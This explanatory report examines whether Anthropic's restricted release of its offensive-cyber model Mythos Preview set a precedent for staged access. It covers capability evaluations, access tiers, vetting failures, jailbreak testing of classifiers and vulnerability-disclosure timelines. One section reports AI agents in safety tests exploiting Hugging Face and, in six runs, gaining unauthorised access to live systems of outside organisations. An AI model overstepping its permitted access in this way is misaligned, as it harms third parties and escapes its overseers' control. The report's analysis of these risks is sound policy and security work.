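# Does releasing offensive-capable AI to trusted partners set a precedent for staged access?

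## What was released to trusted partners, and what a precedent would be

Staged access is the practice of releasing an AI model to some users before others. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, an offensive-capable model, meaning that it can find flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to selected companies and software maintainers so that they could fix their products before attackers had anything comparable. By November 2026 its competitors OpenAI and Google were also running restricted programmes, and the US government had made restricted release a condition for some models. This sequence doesn't establish that the first release set a precedent, because the companies may have developed similarly dangerous models one after another and each chosen the obvious response.

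Access to a model can be limited by type of user as well as by time. Tiered access gives different types of user different capabilities at the same time, or the same capabilities with different safeguards. Safeguards are the trained refusals, automatic filters and account monitoring that limit what a user can get out of a model. A programme can combine staging and tiers, and "restricted access" covers both. Trusted partners are the organisations and people that a developer or a government has vetted and given access.

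### Flaws, exploits and patches

A program that opens pictures might read the size stated in each file and reserve that much memory before copying the picture in. If the programmer forgot to check that the stated size is correct, an attacker can make a file that declares a small size but contains far more data. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, and if the attacker has arranged it carefully, the computer will run it as instructions. The attacker then controls the computer of anyone who opens the picture.

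The missing check is a flaw, or vulnerability. It is a zero-day as long as nobody who could fix the program knows about it, because the maintainers have had zero days to prepare. The doctored picture is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that turns a flaw into a working attack. A patch is a corrected version of the program that includes the missing check. It protects only the people who install it, and it can temporarily increase the risk to everyone else, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

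Maintainers and attackers find the missing check in the same way, by reading the code and noticing that the program uses a number without validating it. They differ only in what they do with the flaw afterwards. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious and to test whether a patch works. Removing a model's ability to attack software would therefore remove much of its ability to defend it. This is why the skill is called "dual-use" and why a developer might choose its users carefully.

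### The launch of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its programme on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) listed twelve launch partners, including the company itself. The other eleven were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, to scan their own code and open-source code. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Google was therefore both a partner and a direct competitor, which matters for any later argument about who learned what from whom.

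Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on, and large numbers of flaw reports are of little use to a project with no one to deal with them.

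Anthropic gave two main reasons for holding the model back. It judged that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, and it expected the ability to spread before long, possibly to actors not committed to deploying it safely. It also lacked safeguards good enough to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones first on a less risky Claude Opus model. The company had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but by its own account the restriction was a stopgap, because it eventually wanted to let customers use models of that class at scale.

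The stopgap was meant to give defenders a period in which they had a capability that attackers lacked. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, a shorter summary of the scheme, calls this a "head start". The programme started small, but in June the company added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it began moving the members into a broader scheme with three tiers of access.

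### Evidence that the capability was real

When a company calls its own product too dangerous to sell, it is also advertising it. Two weeks after the launch, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a debate over whether Mythos Preview had opened an era of AI-aided hacking or Anthropic was exaggerating a fairly normal improvement. The debate also matters for precedent, because if the claimed danger was mostly marketing, rivals who followed were copying a sales technique.

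Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and described three that the maintainers had since patched. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic chose these examples, so they may be more impressive than its typical findings.

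The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and had no product to sell, reported two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In capture-the-flag tasks, which test one skill at a time, a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

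The harder test was a cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview, with a budget of 100 million tokens, completed the range in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done in any attempt. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still rising when the budget ran out, so a larger budget would probably have improved the results.

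Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is limited evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems. A month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

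Neither range had active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it network access. The institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Mozilla also provided evidence from real software, its Firefox browser, which it had spent years hardening. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified 271 vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. The comparison was not controlled, since Mozilla did not say how much effort went into each scan. Mozilla was also collaborating with Anthropic, and finding a vulnerability is not the same as building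 a working exploit. Still, the gap between 271 and 22 is large enough to allow for substantial corrections. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

Mozilla also explained why this should help defenders in the end. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Automated testing covers some parts of the code better than others, and the remaining flaws turn up only when an expert reasons through the source, which is slow and expensive. An attacker can spend months looking for one good flaw this way, but defenders couldn't afford to search a whole program until AI made it cheap. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that human researchers can find and the model could not, and no flaw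 that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that is right, the model finds the same kinds of flaws as experts but more cheaply and in greater numbers, the stock of flaws in a program like Firefox is finite, and a head start can help defenders reduce it. Mozilla also worried that code written by AI may grow too complex for people to follow, in which case new flaws might appear as fast as anyone can find and fix them.

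Tests of two OpenAI models later partly answered the question that AISI had left open in April. AISI had built a tougher range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models broke the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The details come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI spent five months on the range, worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, review the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

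The conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model an initial advantage. The disabled safeguards matter least for a decision about release, because a developer deciding whom to trust with a model needs to know what it can do when its safeguards fail or when the developer has lifted them for a partner. The lack of a security team is a more serious limitation, because a real company would have many hours to notice an intruder. Even so, in less than eight months the models went from succeeding in three of ten attempts on a weak network to succeeding in every completed run on a hardened one.

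### What would count as a precedent

In law, a precedent is a decision that later courts follow, often because they must. AI developers don't have to follow one another's decisions, so two looser senses of the word are useful here.

A market precedent is a practice that rivals adopt because customers, partners or competitors have come to expect it. For instance, a bank that got one developer's model early may expect the same from the next developer that wants its business. A policy precedent is a practice that officials treat as the baseline for later releases, by rule or by pressure. A practice can be one without being the other, either because companies adopt it and no government cares about it, or because a government insists on it when companies would rather drop it.

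Anthropic plainly hoped other AI companies would follow its example. Its announcement invited them to join in "helping to set the standards for the industry" and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. Four tests help to determine whether any companies did follow.

1. Did others follow in time? Without this there is no precedent to discuss. It is weak evidence by itself, because somebody has to go first even when nobody is imitating anybody. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI was already offering governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, while the White House was still negotiating for access to Mythos Preview. An interval that short could mean quick imitation or plans that were already well advanced.
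2. Did they cite or copy the first case? Copying shows best in details that the danger does not dictate. Any worried company might limit access. A named coalition of partners, with credits for them and donations for open-source projects, would be harder to arrive at by accident.
3. Did they persist when it was costly? A restriction that disappears as soon as a rival sells the same capability freely was a fashion. One that survives lost sales has something firmer behind it, though this may be the company's own fear of the model, with no regard for what others did.
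4. Is there now a price for departing from it? The price might be an angry customer, a lost contract or an official who blocks the release. This is the test that comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a norm, and a practice could pass it whatever its origin.

The competing explanation is that developers acted independently because they crossed similar capability thresholds at around the same time. This explanation has a lot in its favor. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is trying to improve, so rivals would develop similar skills without aiming to. They did so quickly. According to gentic.news, AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, with GPT-5.5 scoring 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6% (slightly lower than the score the institute first published for Mythos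 Preview). GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. Anthropic had based its case for urgency on the prediction that rivals would soon develop these skills.

OpenAI had also begun moving towards staged access before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, and did not need that example to limit its own releases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported in December 2025, four months before Anthropic's launch, that OpenAI expected its coming models to pose a "High" risk and thought they might produce working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The company was relying partly on access controls and said it would soon introduce a programme for qualifying users. When it later limited the release of GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) traced the decision to OpenAI's own policy, which ties precautions to the risks a model presents. In one internal test,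 the model had discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack.

It does not rule out Anthropic's influence either, because a written policy leaves a company much discretion over where to set thresholds, what precautions to take and how long to keep them, and a competitor's conduct can shape all of those choices. Rising capability may explain why companies held models back, while the first release may explain how they did it. Cases where capability and conduct diverge are the most likely to separate the two explanations. If two models score about the same and their developers restrict one tightly but sell the other to anybody, capability alone cannot explain the difference. If a company restricts a model weaker than one already on general sale, it is probably responding to what others expect of it.

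## How tiered access works

Defenders and intruders send a dual-use model requests that look the same. Filters can screen the wording, but they can't establish who is asking or whether that person has permission to test the target system. Developers that run restricted programmes therefore vet people and organisations in advance and loosen the safeguards for those who pass.

### The same request at three levels

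OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access that the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme offered at the time. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its default safeguards, vetted defenders could use the same model with looser ones, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

OpenAI first asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, which a defender might use to check that a patch works. The default version either blocked the request and pointed the user to the programme, or declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether the user's software was affected. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable program to run it against. OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit on a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted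 Access declined and suggested ways to check the user's own systems without attacking them. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied, after trying the exploit on a local test service.

The second request named a target but included no evidence that the user had permission to attack it. An intruder could have sent the same request, so whether it was safe to answer depended on OpenAI's earlier checks on the account holder.

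Two layers of safeguards produce these differences. Separate AI systems called classifiers block suspicious requests, and the model itself is trained to decline some tasks. Trusted Access loosened the classifiers. GPT-5.5-Cyber was trained differently, and OpenAI said this training was mainly meant to make it more permissive, not much more capable.

By August OpenAI had reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers, and Daybreak Red gave them specially trained cyber models. That month OpenAI measured how often each version responded to a set of advanced requests, and it reported the results in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3%, and its successor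 GPT-5.6-Cyber to 95.0%.

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests because the model still refused them. But OpenAI chose requests from the more dangerous kinds of security work, and it counted responses rather than successful attacks. Blue probably makes more difference in everyday defence, where the classifiers block requests that the model would otherwise carry out.

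### Applying for access

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the fullest public account of an application for access. The programme has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming reported flaws, and is open to both individuals and organisations. Red Team Access covers exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. The two higher tiers admit only organisations, with up to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access.

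Suppose a bank's red team, the employees who attack the bank's systems to find weaknesses, wants access to the middle tier. An administrator submits one application for the whole bank, with its legal name, address and registration number, and verifies their own identity. (An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.) The bank must then document its security programme, for instance with a recognised certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year. It names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it must show proof of skill through professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report.

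Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm with no accreditation can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although heavy demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government.

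Unsuccessful applicants to Anthropic can try again after seven days. In August, OpenAI allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, and its support staff could not override or explain the result. For its restricted programme, Fairwind, Google runs background checks on an applicant's security history and ethical record, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, so they must already be customers.

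### Using it, and losing it

Once approved, the bank has to secure its accounts. For Red Team Access, it must attest that it uses login methods that a fake website cannot capture, such as hardware security keys. It must also attest that it uses company-controlled devices, limits outgoing network connections and runs background checks on staff. Anthropic takes the bank's word for much of this but enforces some of the rules through software. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements, and if the bank exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses the special access until the bank is back within the limit.

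The bank can use the model only for its own security. Work for clients needs separate approval, normally as a managed service in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished results. Anthropic also forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Google's partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track what those employees do, and may not share or resell the model. OpenAI confines Daybreak to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

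Even after a customer is approved, Daybreak's looser safeguards are off by default, and an administrator has to enable them for particular users or projects. As of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but left the standard safeguards on the more capable GPT-6 Astra. Customers needed Red for looser safeguards on Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber required a further approval on top of Red. OpenAI thus requires more trust as its models improve, without having to move existing customers between tiers.

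Monitoring continues after approval. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, it announced that it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. It promised not to train models on the data and to log human access to it. Keeping the data also creates a risk, because a security team's traffic may describe unpatched flaws. Anthropic exempts some customers and is developing a system that keeps the records on infrastructure the customer controls.

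If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Revocation is technically easy because the model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and the customer never has a copy. But revoking an account doesn't recover the exploits or lists of flaws that the customer has already obtained.

### Five designs for restricting a model

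Developers have restricted offensive-capable models in five ways, which they often combine.

| Design | What the developer restricts | Who can revoke access | What a leaked account would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding the whole model (Mythos Preview) | Any use by the public | Anthropic | A capability that the public cannot get in any form |
| One model with two sets of safeguards (Fable 5 and Mythos 5) | Answers to risky requests | Anthropic, by closing the account or restoring the safeguards | The abilities that the public version's safeguards block |
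| A version trained to refuse less (GPT-5.5-Cyber and its successors) | The permissive version | OpenAI | A model that carries out most dangerous requests |
| Early access before public release | Use before a certain date | The developer, until the public release | The same model the public will get, but during the head start |
| Access through a tool (Claude Security, CodeMender) | Direct instructions to the model | The developer or the company running the tool | One customer's results, including unpatched flaws |

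A government may also be able to force a withdrawal, as the US did with Mythos 5 through export controls. A stolen account is a smaller problem than a stolen model. Anyone who copied a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, could run it without classifiers or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer could not revoke their access.

Withholding the whole model is the simplest design and the easiest to supervise. Anthropic had roughly 50 initial partners for Mythos Preview and about 200 after the June expansion, and it could set security requirements for each. But everyone else, including defenders who had no chance to apply, also goes without the model's harmless abilities.

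Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were an attempt to avoid that drawback. They are the same underlying model, but in Fable 5 classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The design also means that attackers can try to reach the restricted capability by getting past the classifiers on Fable 5, which anyone can buy, instead of stealing a partner's account.

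Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic conceded that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Fable and Mythos models still share one underlying model, and their scores on a test of scientific work differ by less than a percentage point (74.6% and 75.3%).

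When a developer trains a separate version to refuse less, the difference is in the model itself, so it can be stolen. A thief who took GPT-5.5-Cyber would have gained a model that refused less but had little extra skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a more valuable target because OpenAI also trained it to find zero-days and chain exploits together. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but did worse at finding and reporting flaws in another. OpenAI used it to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, which together allowed an escape from one of the browser's protective barriers.

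Early access restricts when each group gets a model. Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, presents Fairwind this way in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calling it an "adaptation window" in which defenders can harden their systems before attackers exploit new capabilities. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* similarly describes Daybreak as a source of unreleased models. That is only partly true, since many of Daybreak's models are also on general sale with standard safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers days after delaying Astra over its hacking abilities, so the company was staging the release of one model while sorting users of another into tiers.

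A tool can give people a model's results without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit, and a person has to approve every patch. A list of flaws is also useful to attackers, so the company running the tool still has to make sure that customers scan only their own code.

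Google's Fairwind is less clear-cut because it is partly a tool and partly a set of privileges for trusted users. The tool, CodeMender, finds flaws and writes patches, and any Google Cloud customer can use it with publicly available models. Only Fairwind's 650 or more partners can use it with a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Fairwind's terms also permit tasks that go well beyond receiving patches, such as simulated attacks and malware analysis.

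### Matching the restriction to the danger

These designs aim for differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. By June 2025, ten months before Project Glasswing, policy researchers had described three approaches to it.

The **promote access** approach suits models with modest abilities. The developer makes the model widely available, perhaps by publishing it outright, and may subsidise defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. More people can then build defensive tools, but nobody can supervise how everyone else uses the model.

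**Manage access** applies to the middle of the range. The developer vets its customers and gives them different privileges. Makers of operating systems might get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms could use the model to demonstrate a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a particular target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version. This is expensive to administer, and poorly designed tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders.

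**Deny by default** is for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a small criminal group the hacking power of a state. Only a few defenders get access, or the developer or a government runs the model for them. The danger is that an attacker steals the model or builds an equivalent while most defenders have never used it.

To choose between them, a developer tests the model in several areas of hacking skill and uses the highest score, since a model that is mediocre in most areas may be superb in one. The developer then considers how much damage an attack on a given defender would cause, and whether that defender can keep the model secure. Safeguards can lower the effective danger and so justify wider access.

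The release of Mythos Preview was close to a deny-by-default approach. Daybreak and Anthropic's current programme manage access, while Google promotes access by offering CodeMender with public models. Anthropic moved towards wider access within six months, while its models were becoming more capable. This makes sense only if its safeguards improved faster than the danger grew, and outsiders have limited means of checking whether they did.

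This work came early enough that any developer could have taken the idea of vetted tiers from it. That three companies ended up with vetted tiers is therefore weak evidence that they copied one another, or that Anthropic set a precedent. The tier names are little better as evidence. OpenAI introduced Blue and Red in August, and Anthropic replaced its single level of access with Defense, Red Team and Specialized in October. Anthropic may have been imitating OpenAI, but both companies were selling to security professionals, who have long called defenders blue teams and authorised attackers red teams.

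### Where vetting fails

The first reported failure came on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an unnamed source, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access that day and had used the model regularly since. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed where the model was hosted, partly from leaked information about the company's habits. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

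David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, citing only the fact that a forum group had gained access. Wider access does generally make a leak more likely, but the reported route ran through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so admitting fewer partners would not have closed it. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes Project Glasswing as confining the model to secure partner and vendor environments. Developers need to vet their vendors as well as their partners.

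Cloud hosting adds another company whose account controls have to work. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced that customers could get both tiers through Amazon's cloud service, which is convenient for defenders who already keep their systems there.

Criminals can also take over an account after its owner has passed every check. When someone logs in to a website, their browser usually stores a session token, a piece of data that keeps them logged in. Malware can steal the token, which lets the thief use the account without logging in. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) examined stolen data from 5,871 infected computers and found thousands of valid tokens for major technology and AI services, along with dozens of working API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. These were ordinary accounts, but the same method would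 work on restricted ones. A hardware key doesn't prevent this, because it protects the login and the token is stolen afterwards.

A developer can also reduce this risk by making keys expire quickly or accepting requests only from known network addresses, as OpenAI does for programs that use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace keys at least every seven days and will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier on 15 December. Neither measure helps much if the attacker controls an approved employee's computer and works from there.

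Resale is harder to detect. Kirk found sellers offering AI access at 70% to 90% off the official price, and one of them had nearly 900 active users. The seller forwards customers' requests through its own accounts, so the developer never deals with the customers. A dishonest partner in a restricted programme could do the same. All three developers forbid resale, but a ban works only if somebody notices the breach, which is one reason for capping the number of users and watching for unusual traffic.

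The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts, some of which may have belonged to legitimate users. It apologised and asked the account holders to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

### When the model itself breaks in

All of these checks concern the person giving the instructions. But offensive-capable models increasingly work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own. An honest user can give such an agent a legitimate task, and the agent may still attack something nobody asked it to touch.

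This happened during safety testing in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations in total. Mythos 5 was among the models involved.

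That is about one run in 23,500, and Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. But all six runs took place in the environment of Irregular, a specialist firm that Anthropic had hired to evaluate its models. Irregular would presumably pass any vetting process, so a stricter identity check would not have prevented them.

Looser safeguards can make this problem worse. A classifier can block an attack on a stranger's server whether the idea came from the user or the model, but a programme for trusted users may remove that classifier. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from "misuse or misalignment". Misalignment means that a model pursues something its users and developers did not intend. The company advised Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments without access to the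 open internet or sensitive systems, to specify which systems and actions they had authorised, and to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out.

Those precautions limit what an agent can reach, so they also help when an intruder has taken over the account. But OpenAI only "strongly encouraged" customers to use the review mode. Anthropic requires limits on outgoing connections for its two higher tiers, but relies on the customer to attest that the limits are in place.

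## How long a head start defenders need

Restricted access gives defenders time, and the software industry already had a rule of thumb for how long a fix should take. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a patch. Many finders also set a deadline and publish the details when it passes, even if the patch isn't ready. For the past decade the usual deadline has been 90 days.

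### How 90 days became the norm

Google did much to establish the figure through Project Zero, its team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software. Before that, Google's researchers had let software makers choose their own timetables for fixes for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

Other organisations already had deadlines. The coordination centre CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, 120. When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90 days to the whole company, it called the choice "middle-of-the-road" and invited other researchers to use the policy verbatim. By July 2025 makers had fixed 95.5% of the team's findings in time, and Project Zero had published the remaining 95 flaws with no patch available. This was a market precedent that no law required anyone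 to follow, but makers who missed the deadline risked having their unpatched flaws published. Anthropic's disclosure policy also used 90 days when the company launched Project Glasswing.

Project Zero's Willis (2025) notes that a patch helps only once users install it, so since 2021 the team had waited 30 days after a patch came out before publishing details of the flaw.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, list three conditions that this system relies on:

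- Attackers do not already know about the flaw.
- The maker can patch the flaw before somebody else finds it independently.
- Attackers need longer to work out an exploit from the patch than users need to install it.

AI has weakened all three. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Attackers with similar tools may find the same ones. According to the security firm VulnCheck, another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. Attackers can also use language models to work backwards quickly from a patch to an exploit, as The Decoder reports in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no delay between patch and exploit.

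On 13 November 2026 Google's Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. It will now publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whatever the maker has done, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a cut from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Despite the close timing, a shared problem explains the two announcements better than copying does, because Google had consulted software makers beforehand and the policies differ. Anthropic sorts flaws by severity, which Google refuses to do, and still waits after a patch before publishing full details.

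Shorter deadlines also carry risks. Makers told Google that suddenly shortening them would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI can't replace a process that depends on people and trust.

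### A race with a delayed start

If keeping a flaw secret no longer gives defenders enough time, a developer might do better to hold back the model that finds the flaws. In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues modeled this idea as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week.

1. The developer chooses a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker has to make do with the previous one until the window closes. If W is zero, both get the new model at once. The developer can also withhold it from both for the whole game.
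2. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can work backwards from it instead.
3. An attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the model the player has. After a failure the player can try again the next week.
4. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week. A week of attacks does 1 unit of damage if no user has the patch, and less as users install it.
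5. The developer chooses the W that gives the highest value of *defender welfare − c × W*. Welfare is negative, since it consists of the damage plus a small cost for each step the defender takes, and c is the cost to the developer of withholding the model for a week.

The researchers work out the best moves for the last week of the game, then for the week before it, and so on back to the start. They repeat this for every possible window.

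Their estimates of the weekly chances of success for the last two models in the study were as follows.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Building an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Working back from a patch to an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Writing a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Testing a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. An attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks to get an exploit. A defender with the same model needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks to ship a patch, where the final 1 is the week of shipping, which always succeeds. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks to get an exploit.

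| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everybody | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving everyone Mythos Preview speeds up both attackers and defenders but doubles the attackers' lead, because defenders have more steps to complete and the model improved most at building exploits. If only defenders get the model, they finish first.

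Even then, users remain vulnerable until they install the patch. The average time to fix a known flaw is 63 days in industry data, so Landolt and colleagues assume that users install a patch at a steady rate over nine weeks. On that assumption, a patch shipped in week 10.2 reaches the last users in about week 19, and an attacker who is ready in week 11.7 can still hit more than 80% of users at first.

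The head start thus reduces the damage without preventing it. On these averages, a single flaw does about 7.6 units of damage if everybody gets Mythos Preview and about 3.1 if only defenders do. The average gain from the head start is smaller in the full calculation, at 2.17 units per flaw, because that calculation includes luck and the route through the patch.

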